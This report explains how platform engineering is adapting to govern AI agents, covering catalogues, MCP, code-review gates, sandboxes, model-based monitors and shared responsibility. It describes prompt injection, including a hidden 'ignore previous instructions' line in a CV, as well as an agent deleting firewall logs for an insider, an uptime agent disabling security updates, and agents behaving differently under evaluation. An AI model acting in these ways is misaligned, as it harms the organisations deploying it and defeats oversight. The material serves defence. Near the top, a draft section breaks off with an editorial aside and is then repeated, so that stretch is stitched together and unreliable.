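# How software platform engineering is reorganizing around governing AI agents

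## Platform teams, AI agents, and two places to put a safeguard

Platform engineering is the practice of building and running shared tools and services so that a company's developers can ship software without setting up the infrastructure themselves. A platform team does this work, and its customers are its own colleagues. The team builds an internal developer platform, which consists of a catalogue of services, templates, pipelines that test and deploy code, and the portals and programming interfaces developers use to access them.

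The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source software body, publishes a maturity model for platform engineering that describes how developers get a database with and without a good platform. At a bank with no real platform, a developer learns from a friend that it is possible to request an account with Amazon's cloud service, finds a setup script on another team, and copies passwords between systems by hand. At a company further along, a team requests a database through an easy process, waits almost no time, and gets backups and monitoring included. Engineers call this a golden path, meaning a supported way to do a common task with the company's rules built in, so developers don't have to remember steps such as setting up backups.

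Platform engineering descends from DevOps, an effort to bring together the people who write software and those who operate it. Companies then adopted Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and split their applications into small services, each with its own needs for deployment, networking, security and monitoring. According to CNCF's July 2026 account, platforms arose because no single development team could reasonably master all of that. The name is recent, and CNCF's *Cloud Native Live Introduction to Platform Engineering Maturity Model* dates the foundation's white paper defining platforms to April 2023. By 2025, 90% of organisations reported using an internal developer platform, according to DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery.

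DevSecOps and cloud security are both closely related to platform engineering. DevSecOps puts security checks inside the delivery pipeline instead of after it. For example, a scan for known vulnerabilities might run whenever a developer submits code, and a failed scan stops the release. The platform team often runs the pipeline, so the two jobs overlap, and DORA recommends "shifting down" complexity such as security policy from individual developers into the platform. Cloud security protects the accounts, permissions, networks and data that a company keeps on rented infrastructure. The vendor secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there, but SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) notes that early customers often believed the vendor was protecting their data too. Agents renew this confusion over who is responsible for what, and they add a third party, the laboratory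 that trained the model.

### What an agent is, and why a platform team should care

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a human. In Anthropic's example, its model Claude transcribes the receipts from a business trip, picks out the amounts and submits them as an expense claim. The company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't have the cap amount, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

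The model needs tools to file the receipt as well as read it. It also needs credentials, the keys and tokens that prove to another system who is making a request, or the expense system would reject it. Each request to an outside program is a tool call, and many agents now make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools and data sources. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026), written by a maintainer of the protocol, describes the July 2026 revision, the largest since launch. The revision lets companies run MCP servers like ordinary web services and control access to them through their own login system.

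None of this would trouble a platform team much if agents behaved like scripts. A deployment script performs the steps its author wrote, in order, and a reviewer can read them beforehand. An agent chooses its steps as it runs. Identical prompts can lead to different actions, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

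Companies have long governed developers, who also choose their own steps, but agents are harder to govern. An agent can work faster than people can monitor it, and it can run in as many copies as someone will pay for. Some agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the people in charge do not always see them. An agent might also obey a line in a file telling the reader to email the customer list to a stranger, which a developer would ignore.

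This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV. SQL injection is an older, similar attack that gets a database to run text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the input separately from the command, so that the database never treats one as the other. Language models have no such separation, because they receive instructions and data as a single run of text and predict what comes next. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely did. He calls the model an "inherently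 confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into using its privileges.

If nobody can be sure that an agent will refuse a harmful request, its permissions matter a great deal. Security engineers already had a rule for limiting permissions, called least privilege, which gives a user or program only those its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs patches on company devices and has broad write access to their files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no right to delete them. If the agent only had permission to install patches, it could not have deleted the logs. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) goes further and proposes adjusting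 an agent's permissions to its current task, so that it cannot delete files while its user wants help with creative writing.

An agent can be a user of a platform or a workload running on it, and the two roles need different checks. CNCF points out that earlier platforms assumed their users were human developers, whereas agents now provision infrastructure, deploy applications and investigate failures themselves. When an agent is a user, the platform team has to decide what it may ask the platform to do, and the natural place to check this is the interface that receives the request. When an agent is a workload, the platform runs it for the company as it would run a web shop. A customer-support agent, for example, needs hosting, monitoring and somebody to call when it breaks. The team then has to consider what the agent can reach while running, which depends on the network and environment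 around it. A coding agent that a company hosts on its own platform is both a user and a workload, so it needs both sets of checks.

### Inside the model or outside it

A company worried about what an agent might do with its customer database can look for a safeguard inside the model or outside it.

Safeguards inside the model come from training. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing to ask rather than assuming. Díaz and colleagues describe adversarial training, in which developers show a model many examples of prompt injection and teach it to ignore or flag the planted instructions. Such training and the testing that accompanies it are model-level alignment, which tries to make the model itself disposed to act as intended. In its May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic concedes that these measures shape what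 an agent tends to do but do not limit what it could do.

Runtime governance, which sits outside the model, means deciding, limiting and recording what an agent does while it runs. It comes in two quite different kinds.

A deterministic control applies a fixed rule, such as a permission or a network block, regardless of the model's output. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, software between a purchasing agent and the shop blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm any between $100 and $500. Neither the model's arguments nor text injected by an attacker can change these limits. Policy engines and sandboxes are also deterministic controls. However, fixed rules take little account of context. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be summarising the document for its owner or leaking it to a thief, and a simple rule that allows or blocks all such emails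 gets one of those cases wrong.

A model-based monitor is a second model that evaluates the agent's actions or reasoning and may block or flag them. It can take context into account, so it has some chance of telling the summary from the leak, but it can also be fooled, and its mistakes are hard to predict. Anthropic reports that the monitor in its coding agent, a feature called auto mode, catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions before they execute.

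Writers sort these safeguards differently. Díaz and colleagues put monitors in the same layer as training, since both rest on a model's judgement, and Anthropic likewise counts classifiers among its model defences. This grouping seems right to me as a statement about reliability.

That last sentence is garbled and slips into the first person, so discard the draft above. The complete section follows.

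## Platform teams, AI agents, and two places to put a safeguard

Platform engineering is the practice of building and running shared tools and services so that a company's developers can ship software without setting up the infrastructure themselves. A platform team within the company does this work. It builds an internal developer platform, which consists of a catalogue of services, templates, pipelines that test and deploy code, and the portals and programming interfaces developers use to reach them.

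A platform makes it easier for developers to get a database. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source software body, illustrates this in its maturity model for platform engineering, with scenarios from both ends of the scale. At a bank with no real platform, a developer learns from a friend that they can request an Amazon cloud account, finds a setup script on another team, and copies passwords between systems by hand. At a company further along, a team requests a database through an easy process and gets it almost immediately, with backups and monitoring included. Engineers call this a golden path, a supported way to do a common task with the company's rules built in, so developers don't have to remember steps such as setting up backups.

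Platform engineering descends from DevOps, an effort to bring together the people who write software and those who operate it. Companies then adopted Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and split their applications into small services, each with its own deployment, networking, security and monitoring needs. According to a July 2026 account by CNCF, platforms arose because no single development team could reasonably master all of this. CNCF's *Cloud Native Live Introduction to Platform Engineering Maturity Model* dates the foundation's white paper defining such platforms to April 2023. By 2025, 90% of organisations reported using one, according to DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery.

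DevSecOps, a field related to platform engineering, puts security checks inside the delivery pipeline instead of after it. For example, a scan for known vulnerabilities runs whenever a developer submits code, and a failed scan stops the release. The platform team often runs the pipeline, so the two jobs overlap, and DORA recommends "shifting down" complexity such as security policy from individual developers into the platform. Cloud security covers the accounts, permissions, networks and data that a company keeps on rented infrastructure. The vendor secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts inside, but SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) reports that early customers often believed the vendor was looking after their data too. Agents renew this confusion over who is responsible and add another party, the lab that trained the model.

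### What an agent is, and why a platform team should care

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a human. In the paper's example, Anthropic's model, Claude, transcribes the receipts from a business trip, picks out the amounts and submits them as an expense claim. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

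Without tools, the model could read the receipt but not file it. The expense system would also reject its requests without credentials, the keys and tokens that prove to another system who is making a request. Each request to an outside program is a tool call, and many agents now make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools and data sources. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026), written by a maintainer of the protocol, describes the July 2026 revision, the largest since launch. The revision lets companies run MCP servers like ordinary web services and use their own login systems to control who can reach them.

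This would be a minor concern for a platform team if an agent behaved like a script. A deployment script performs the steps its author wrote, in order, and a reviewer can read it beforehand. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. Even identical prompts can lead to different actions, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

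Companies have long governed developers, who also choose their own steps, but agents are harder to govern. An agent can work faster than people can monitor it, and it can run in as many copies as someone will pay for. Some agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the people in charge do not always see them. An agent might also follow instructions that a developer would ignore, such as a line in a file telling the reader to email the customer list to a stranger.

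In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV. SQL injection, an older attack, similarly gets a database to run text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the input separately from the command, so that the database never treats one as the other. They can't do this with a language model, because it receives instructions and data as a single run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely did, and calls the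 model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged outsider can trick into using its privileges.

If nobody can be sure that an agent will refuse a harmful request, it is important to limit what the agent can do. Security engineers already had a rule for this called least privilege, which gives a user or program only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an agent that installs patches on company devices and has broad write access to their files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. If the agent had permission only to install patches, it could not have deleted the logs. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) goes further and proposes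 that permissions change with the current task, so that an agent cannot delete files while its user wants help with creative writing.

An AI agent can be a user of a platform or a workload running on it, and the two roles need different checks. CNCF points out that earlier platforms assumed a human developer as the user, whereas agents now provision infrastructure, deploy applications and investigate failures themselves. Checks on these agents should limit what they may request, and naturally belong at the interface where the requests arrive. An agent that is a workload, such as a customer-support agent, needs hosting, monitoring and somebody to call when it breaks, just as a web shop does. Checks on this kind of agent should limit what it can reach once it is running, which depends on the network and environment around it. A coding agent that a company hosts on its own platform has both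 roles and needs both sets of checks.

### Inside the model or outside it

A company worried about what an agent might do with its customer database can look for a safeguard inside the model or outside it.

One place to put a safeguard is inside the model, through training. Anthropic puts Claude into ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. Díaz and colleagues describe adversarial training, in which developers show a model many examples of prompt injection and teach it to ignore the planted instructions or flag them. Such training and the testing that accompanies it are model-level alignment, which tries to make the model itself tend to act as intended. In its May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic concedes that these measures shape what an agent tends to do but do not limit what it could do.

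Runtime governance means deciding, limiting and recording what an agent does while it runs. It happens outside the model and comes in two kinds.

A deterministic control applies a fixed rule, such as a permission or a network block, regardless of the model's output. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent. Software between the agent and the shop blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm anything between $100 and $500. Neither the model's output nor text injected by an attacker can change the threshold. Policy engines, which check proposed actions against written rules, and sandboxes, which isolate the agent's computing environment, are also deterministic controls. Fixed rules take little account of context. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be summarising the document for its owner or leaking it to a thief, and a simple rule that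 either allows or blocks all such emails gets one of those cases wrong.

A model-based monitor is a second model that judges the agent's actions or reasoning and may block or flag them. Because it can take context into account, it may be able to tell the summary from the leak. It can also be fooled, and its mistakes are hard to predict. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent, approves or stops actions in the user's place. Anthropic reports that it catches roughly 83% of "overeager" behaviour before execution, so about one case in six gets through.

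Díaz and colleagues put monitors in the same layer as training because both rely on a model's judgement, and Anthropic likewise counts classifiers among its model defences. The grouping is a sensible guide to reliability, but it obscures who can apply each safeguard. A bank can buy a monitor and attach it to a model whose training it cannot change, which makes the monitor a runtime control like any other. Somebody still had to train the monitor to judge well, so a company that relies on one has moved part of the alignment problem into another model.

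Who owns a safeguard depends roughly on where it sits. The laboratory trains the model, while a monitor may come from the laboratory, as auto mode does, or from a security vendor. Deterministic controls usually belong to the deploying company, often to its platform team, which sets the network rules and issues the credentials even when a cloud provider sells the software. The main exception is laboratories that sell finished agents, because they also build these controls. For example, Anthropic runs the code written by its office agent, Claude Cowork, in a virtual machine, a simulated computer cut off from most of the real one.

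### What it would mean to displace alignment

In *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, Cruz (2026) proposes a layer of software "above the model and below the application" that watches an agent and intervenes while it works. Cruz maintains that this layer complements the existing ones and replaces none of them, which is true almost by definition on an architecture diagram. But the new layer may still change how much people need from the model, how much they pay for it, or what they expect of its maker, and each of these is a separate empirical question.

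Runtime governance would replace alignment in function if it prevented harm whatever the model was disposed to do. Díaz and colleagues want something close to this for the worst cases: boundaries that hold even if the agent's reasoning becomes "compromised or misaligned". Researchers could test this by running a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one, perhaps one told to steal data, under the same controls and comparing the share of tasks that end in harm. If both shares are near zero, the controls are enough on their own to prevent that harm. If the badly behaved model's share stays well above the other's, the model's dispositions still matter. The test also has to measure how much useful work gets done, because controls that blocked every action would bring both shares to zero.

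The result will surely vary with the harm. A network block keeps an agent away from a forbidden server whether or not the model is aligned. Runtime governance has more difficulty with harms that an agent can do using only the permissions its job requires. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates because they cause reboots. A rule can forbid this, but only once someone has thought of it.

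Displacement in effort would mean that people and money move from alignment to runtime controls. Anthropic writes that containment is where its engineering "has devoted the most effort", but it is comparing containment with human approval of an agent's actions, not with alignment research. Testing for displacement would require the laboratories' budgets or headcounts over time. A bank that hires ten engineers to govern agents does not reduce alignment work directly, because it had no one doing that work. Its spending could still matter indirectly if customers with good runtime controls stopped asking for better-aligned models.

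Responsibility would be displaced if the deployer took the blame for failures that the model developer could have prevented. The industry is now writing rules for who is responsible. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, divides responsibility for a prompt injection that makes a customer chatbot expose personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, the platform provider for isolating customers from one another, the application developer for the access controls that should have blocked the chatbot from the data, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and responding to the incident. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) instead gives an "Agent Owner" ultimate accountability for everything an agent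 does, which the owner cannot delegate. If that owner is normally the deploying company, the model developer's share of responsibility could become hard to see.

Whether controls work, who is blamed for failures, and how much is spent on alignment can vary independently. Controls might work without changing alignment budgets. Blame might also shift to deployers whose controls do not work. That would be the worst outcome, because the developer, which has the best access to the model, would have less reason to fix it.

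Evidence on function has to come mainly from controlled tests, because only these let researchers hold the controls fixed while swapping the model. But Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that companies test their agents by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may change their behaviour under evaluation. That undermines tests of a model's dispositions, and it can also undermine tests of the controls, because a model that behaves well during a test won't try to get past them.

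Incident reports show which safeguard failed in real use, and sometimes who was blamed. They are poor evidence of how often safeguards succeed, because an attack that a sandbox stopped may never be reported. When several agents share a task, even the cause of a failure can be hard to trace. Surveys of practitioners can show where deploying companies put their effort, including what they buy and whom they hire, but not what a laboratory would otherwise have spent on training. Product documentation establishes what a control is supposed to do and whom the vendor holds responsible for setting it up. The arguments of the people involved help identify where they actually disagree, but many of these people sell one of the safeguards.

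## How developer platforms and delivery pipelines are changing for agents

A company's software catalogue lists what it runs and who is responsible for each item. When a payments service fails, the engineer on call uses the catalogue to find its owner. Companies also need to know which agents exist, what tools they can call and whom to contact about them, so the makers of developer portals have begun extending their catalogues to include agents.

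### Agents and their tools in the catalogue

Backstage, an open-source framework for building developer portals, describes each service in a short text file that names its owner. Backstage's *AI in the Software Catalog* documents two newer types of entry. One covers AI resources, which are skills (reusable instructions that teach a coding agent a type of task) and rules for agents to follow. The other covers MCP servers and gives the address where agents can reach them. Both require an owner and a lifecycle stage, such as experimental or production.

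The documentation includes an example rule, "no-direct-db-access", against AI tools generating direct database queries, because all access should go through a service that keeps an audit trail. Backstage only records the rule and points to a file with its text, which a coding agent reads as context. The entry doesn't block queries, so the agent may still make them. A company that wanted to enforce the rule deterministically would withhold the database password from the agent.

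Not every customer has these entries yet. According to The Platform Log's *Building AI plugins for Backstage*, the AI resource type shipped in Backstage 1.51, but automatic import of skill files was still only planned. Version 1.10 of Red Hat Developer Hub, a commercial product built on Backstage, is based on Backstage 1.49.4, which predates the new type (Red Hat, 2026).

Port, a company that sells a developer portal, goes further and registers the agents themselves. Port's *Agent management* describes a registry that includes agents running elsewhere, such as on Amazon's cloud or in the coding tool Cursor. Port also offers a golden path for making agents. An engineer picks a model, tools, network and use case, and the platform returns an agent with an identity and approved tool access already set up. This is better than an inventory filled in afterwards because the agent has an owner and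 limits from the start. It does nothing about agents that developers build outside the path, unless Port can discover them on a platform it supports.

In some products, registering a tool also gives agents access to it. For example, adding an MCP server to the catalogue in Spotify's commercial version of Backstage makes the server available to agents. Spotify advises customers to enable only read-only servers from trusted sources. Editing such a catalogue file now changes what agents can do, not just what people can look up, so it deserves the same review as a change to permissions.

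GitLab, which hosts code and sells its own agents, offered a catalogue of ready-made agents that included some by outside contributors. Any project maintainer could enable them, and administrators could not stop it. GitLab's *PMM What's Shipping* records that at least one customer shut down its trial after finding an outsider's hackathon agent in its namespace, the area of GitLab that holds a customer's projects. GitLab does not name the customer and tells the story to justify new administrator controls, but the story is more believable than the average customer testimonial because it embarrasses GitLab.

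### Golden paths that an agent can call

People use a portal through web pages, but agents need an interface they can call directly, which for most portals now means MCP. Backstage's *MCP Actions Backend* documents a module that turns a portal's actions into MCP tools. Coding agents can then search the catalogue. They can also run software templates, Backstage's form of golden path, according to its overview of AI features.

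In an example from Port, an engineer asks a coding agent to add an endpoint to a payments service. The agent looks up the service's owner, dependencies and standards in Port, then creates a preview environment and runs tests through the same self-service workflows that a person would use. Port can also start an agent automatically. When a new vulnerability appears, a workflow sends a remediation agent through the affected services, and the teams that own them find proposed fixes in the morning. Port's *Build agents* describes a setting that makes an agent's actions wait for manual approval.

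Backstage labels each action by whether it only reads data and whether it can destroy anything, and it treats unlabeled actions as destructive. The coding tool can use these labels to warn its user but doesn't have to. For a firmer limit, a platform team can set up a separate MCP server that filters out destructive actions. However, Backstage always keeps its default server running with every registered action exposed, so the filter restricts only agents that connect to the separate server. The platform team still needs permissions that apply whichever server an agent uses.

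Port's virtual MCP servers also expose a chosen subset of tools and let the platform team preset some of their arguments. A company could give an agent a deployment tool that always deploys to the test environment. The agent then can't pick the wrong environment when it calls the tool, whether by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated the call.

By default, Backstage logs each tool call with the tool's name and whether the caller was a user or a service. It omits the user's identity, the agent's request and the result because they may be sensitive. It records the agent's name only if the client supplies it. With these settings, a team investigating an incident could see that a user's agent ran a template, but not whose agent it was or what it created. Administrators can turn on the omitted fields, but they have to do so before the incident for its records to include them.

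Red Hat Developer Hub shows how quickly developer platforms are changing for agents. In November 2025, its MCP integration was a developer preview for asking questions about the catalogue and technical documents, according to insideHPC's *Red Hat Developer Hub 1.8 to Offer Context-Aware AI, Governance and Self-Service* (2025). By March 2026, Red Hat (2026) had listed more MCP tools among the new features of version 1.9.

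### How code hosts treat an agent's changes

Developers normally propose changes to shared code through a pull request, which lets colleagues see the change and runs automated checks before anyone merges it. Coding agents use the same process, so the service that hosts the code needs rules for what an agent can access while it works and who can approve the result.

GitHub's *Application card* describes how its Copilot cloud agent handles a bug that a developer assigns to it. The agent works in a temporary environment that GitHub destroys afterwards. It can reach only one repository and push to only one branch, never directly to the main one. It gets only the secrets that somebody has put in a separate environment for Copilot, not those that the developer's company stores for its other automated jobs. A firewall restricts its outgoing connections. As the agent writes code, GitHub scans it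 for vulnerabilities, leaked credentials and risky dependencies, and the agent tries to fix what the scans find.

People then have two chances to stop the change. The first is before automated workflows run on Copilot's pull request. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so someone with write access must approve the workflows first, because a malicious edit to a workflow file could leak any secrets the workflow holds. The second is the review. If the repository requires approvals, the developer who asked Copilot for the change cannot supply one, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so someone else must review it.

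In 2026 GitHub added settings that make both of these gates optional. In March, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets workflows run without waiting for a person's approval, so that test results arrive sooner. GitHub warns that this may give unreviewed code write access to the repository or access to its secrets. In September, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview in which an AI reviewer's approval counts towards the required number. Both settings are off by default, and administrators can restrict the AI reviewer to certain file paths. GitHub tightened other controls in the same period. *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes how an organisation's administrators can now keep the firewall on in every repository.

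The September announcement mentions no exception for code that Copilot's own agent wrote. If there is none, a developer in a repository that requires one approval could ask Copilot for a change, get Copilot's approval, and merge the change without a second person reading it.

GitHub published figures on how well its AI reviewer performs on 30 November 2026, in a post that Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. The product runs several AI reviewers on each pull request and combines their findings. If each reviewer has probability p of catching a given bug, and the reviewers are independent, the probability that at least one of n reviewers catches it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 60%, two reviewers catch the bug 84% of the time and three catch it 94%.

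This calculation only works if the reviewers miss different bugs. Copies of the same model have the same blind spots, and GitHub found diminishing returns after the third run. At $3 per pull request, mixing models from OpenAI and Anthropic raised the share of critical bugs found on GitHub's benchmark from 61.3% to 66.2%. In live use, the middle tier of the product found 61% of real issues and the most expensive tier found 67%.

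The best version of GitHub's AI reviewer still misses about a third of the issues. The true share is probably higher, because GitHub estimates the total from problems that other agents or people noticed, which leaves out bugs that everyone missed. The post gives no comparable figure for human reviewers, who also miss plenty of bugs. It measures performance on ordinary pull requests, which is weak evidence about code written by an agent that was affected by a prompt injection. GitHub's application card advises customers to use the AI reviewer to supplement human review, not to replace it.

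GitLab achieves a similar separation between requester and approver by a different method. Its agents normally act under a composite identity, a credential that combines an account for the agent with the person who started the task. The agent's account creates the commits, but the person is listed as author of the merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), according to GitLab's *Composite identity*. By default, GitLab doesn't let people approve their own merge requests. *Composite Identity*, a guide for GitLab's developers, points out that if the agent were the author, the person who prompted it could approve the work. GitLab considers prompting an AI to write code equivalent, for compliance purposes, to writing it oneself.

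GitHub instead lists Copilot as the author of its commits and the person as co-author, and uses a separate rule to not count that person's approval. Each commit also links to a log of the agent's session. Either method gives an investigator a record of both the agent and the person behind it.

GitLab's method has a gap when no person started the task. A scheduled automation runs under the agent's account alone, so that account is both author and committer. The rule against self-approval then excludes no human, and the engineer who set up the schedule could presumably approve the output. GitLab also lets administrators exempt chosen service accounts from approval policies. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* presents this as a convenience for automation such as version updates, but a company would need to check that no agent's account is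 on the exemption list.

Defaults also matter for network access. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* states that an agent's job can reach only the company's GitLab instance unless someone allows more, a limit enforced by a sandbox. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the sandbox cannot start, the job runs anyway, prints a warning and can connect to anything its host machine can reach. Administrators can change a setting to make the job fail instead. A bank should do this, but its administrators have to know the setting exists.

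### Checks on instructions, skills and MCP servers

An agent's behaviour depends on instruction files, skills and a list of MCP servers, many of which are stored in the repository as ordinary text. A reviewer who reads only the code the agent writes will miss changes to these files. One edited instruction can affect many later sessions, including those of developers who never saw the edit. In its guide to governing agents, GitHub recommends rules that require a person to review any change to these files.

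A GitLab project can include a configuration file with commands that run before an agent starts. These commands run outside the sandbox, with access to the credentials of whoever started the agent, not of whoever wrote the commands. An attacker who can edit the file could therefore wait for a more privileged colleague to start an agent and then use that colleague's access. GitLab recommends that trusted owners approve every change to the file. According to GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax*, GitLab reads the file only from the project's default branch, so an edit on an unreviewed branch has no effect.

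Registries of approved MCP servers are a weaker check than they sound. GitHub lets companies restrict developers to servers on an approved list, but it enforces the list by matching server names, and the restriction doesn't apply to the cloud agent and can be bypassed. GitHub tells customers not to treat the list as a hard security boundary. For developers' own tools, GitHub relies mainly on people reviewing the configuration file that specifies which servers to use.

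GitLab is more restrictive about what enters its catalogue. According to *MCP servers in the AI Catalog*, the catalogue accepts only vetted or partner servers and rejects arbitrary addresses. In the release the document describes, the feature is experimental and can't yet restrict individual tools within a server, so approving a server means accepting every tool on it.

Rules for individual tools are hard to get right. GitLab lets administrators set a tool to allow, ask or deny. While extending these rules to MCP, GitLab developers documented a bug: after an administrator denied the tool that reads comments on a work item, an agent could still read them through an MCP tool with a slightly different name. The deterministic control enforced the rule as written, but the rule covered less than the administrator thought. GitLab's fix, which is behind a feature flag, links the two names so that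 a denial covers both.

Automated checks on these components mostly catch mistakes. Since June 2026, GitLab (2026) has checked agent workflows for missing inputs and unknown parameters before saving them. This helps prevent broken pipelines, but a malicious workflow with correct syntax would pass. The person who reviews a skill's file is still largely responsible for judging whether its instructions are safe.

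### What this asks of platform teams

Proposals for how platform teams should organise this work are more speculative than the product features. At the start of 2026, CNCF (2026) forecast that companies would govern autonomous systems through four control mechanisms: golden paths, guardrails, safety nets and manual review. Guardrails block prohibited actions, such as making a storage bucket public. Safety nets detect failures and help to undo them, for example by rolling back a bad release. Manual review leaves high-risk or expensive decisions to people.

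This is a sensible way to sort controls over agents, but the forecast is mostly about agents operating the controls. CNCF expects agents to build infrastructure from a plain-language request, shut down unused resources, and translate compliance standards, such as those for payment cards, into executable guardrails. Platform engineers would curate the golden paths and check their quality. Site reliability engineers, who keep services running, would set the tolerances within which agents repair failures. Even in manual review, an agent would prepare the risk score and recommend whether to go ahead.

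Under CNCF's plan, a guardrail written by an agent is a fixed rule once it is running, but whether it blocks the right things depends on the model that wrote it. CNCF also expects the agent that enforces the guardrails to generate the audit reports about them. GitLab takes steps to stop people from approving work they requested, and for the same reason an agent should not report on its own enforcement. A team adopting CNCF's plan would do better to have people review the agent's guardrails and to collect audit evidence from a separate system.

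"Platform Engineering 2.0" is a broader proposal from a white paper by the software company Broadcom and the community site platformengineering.org. The summary CNCF published has five pillars: support for AI workloads, service to more kinds of users, cost controls, security built into the platform, and interchangeable components. Agents appear as users with their own access limits. Much of the rest, such as allocating graphics processors and showing managers what they spend, has little to do with governing agents.

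Pankaj Gupta of Broadcom makes the most useful argument for the proposal in a sponsored article for Platform Engineering in November 2026. Gupta argues that golden paths rely on a human to choose them, understand what they do, and notice if the result looks wrong. A developer who asks for a small test database and receives an enormous one will probably question the cost, but an agent may carry on with its task. Gupta therefore wants platforms to move from fulfilling requests towards deciding whether to authorise them. Broadcom sells infrastructure for this, but the argument about golden paths doesn't depend on buying it.

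GitHub's guide recommends making a team of "AI managers" responsible for agents without making them owners of the whole enterprise account. These managers review which models developers may use and maintain shared agents, among other duties, and GitHub provides a separate tutorial for them on guardrails. Someone also has to set spending limits, since a session can last up to 59 minutes and uses paid computing time. GitHub advises keeping central rules few and leaving most instructions to individual teams, because generic instructions add cost to every request without improving the results.

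Reading agent transcripts is probably the least familiar task. The transcripts contain the agent's reasoning and the commands it ran. GitHub recommends checking a sample of them in repositories that contain secrets or infrastructure code, looking for agents that change files outside their task or ignore their instructions. Companies can send GitHub's audit logs, which record events such as commits and policy changes, to their security monitoring systems, but they cannot export the transcripts. A person has to open them on GitHub's website, which is manageable for ten sessions a week but impractical for ten thousand.

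Ordinary developers also take on new duties. Under GitHub's guidance, the person who starts an agent is the first reviewer of its work, and whoever approves the pull request shares responsibility for the result. The platform team supplies the checks but isn't responsible for everything that passes them. LeadDev's *Governance is the platform problem worth solving* (2026), a notice for a panel on AI governance, warns that developers find ways around guardrails that aren't accurate enough to rely on.

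### Is this ordinary platform work with a new name?

A sceptical platform engineer could argue that little of this is new. Catalogues already had owners, and companies already protected their main branch, scanned code, limited secrets, used temporary build machines and kept audit logs. Open-source projects had long held back workflows on strangers' pull requests, and GitHub applied that rule to Copilot. Even the vendors partly agree. Red Hat tells platform engineers that their existing catalogues and golden paths are the right foundation, and that agents mainly need a programmatic layer on top. GitHub calls agent governance "an additive layer, not a replacement" for existing security practice.

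The sceptic is right about most of the components. Companies that already do these things well have a large head start. Others should fix their branch protection before buying products marketed as agentic.

Some of the work is different in kind, though. Plain English has become a form of configuration. A sentence in an instruction file can change what an agent does, but no tool can check it the way a compiler checks code. GitHub notes that different environments support different instruction files, so an agent can behave differently in the same repository depending on where it runs. The rule against approving one's own work has also become more complicated. It was simple when the person who wanted a change usually wrote it, but GitLab and GitHub both had to rework it once a person could request a change and an agent could write it.

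An agent can also become unsafe partway through a task. Gupta points out that it may read a malicious instruction while its credentials stay the same. A login check cannot detect this, so the platform has to check each tool call. Most portals had no reason to do that when their users were people filling in forms.

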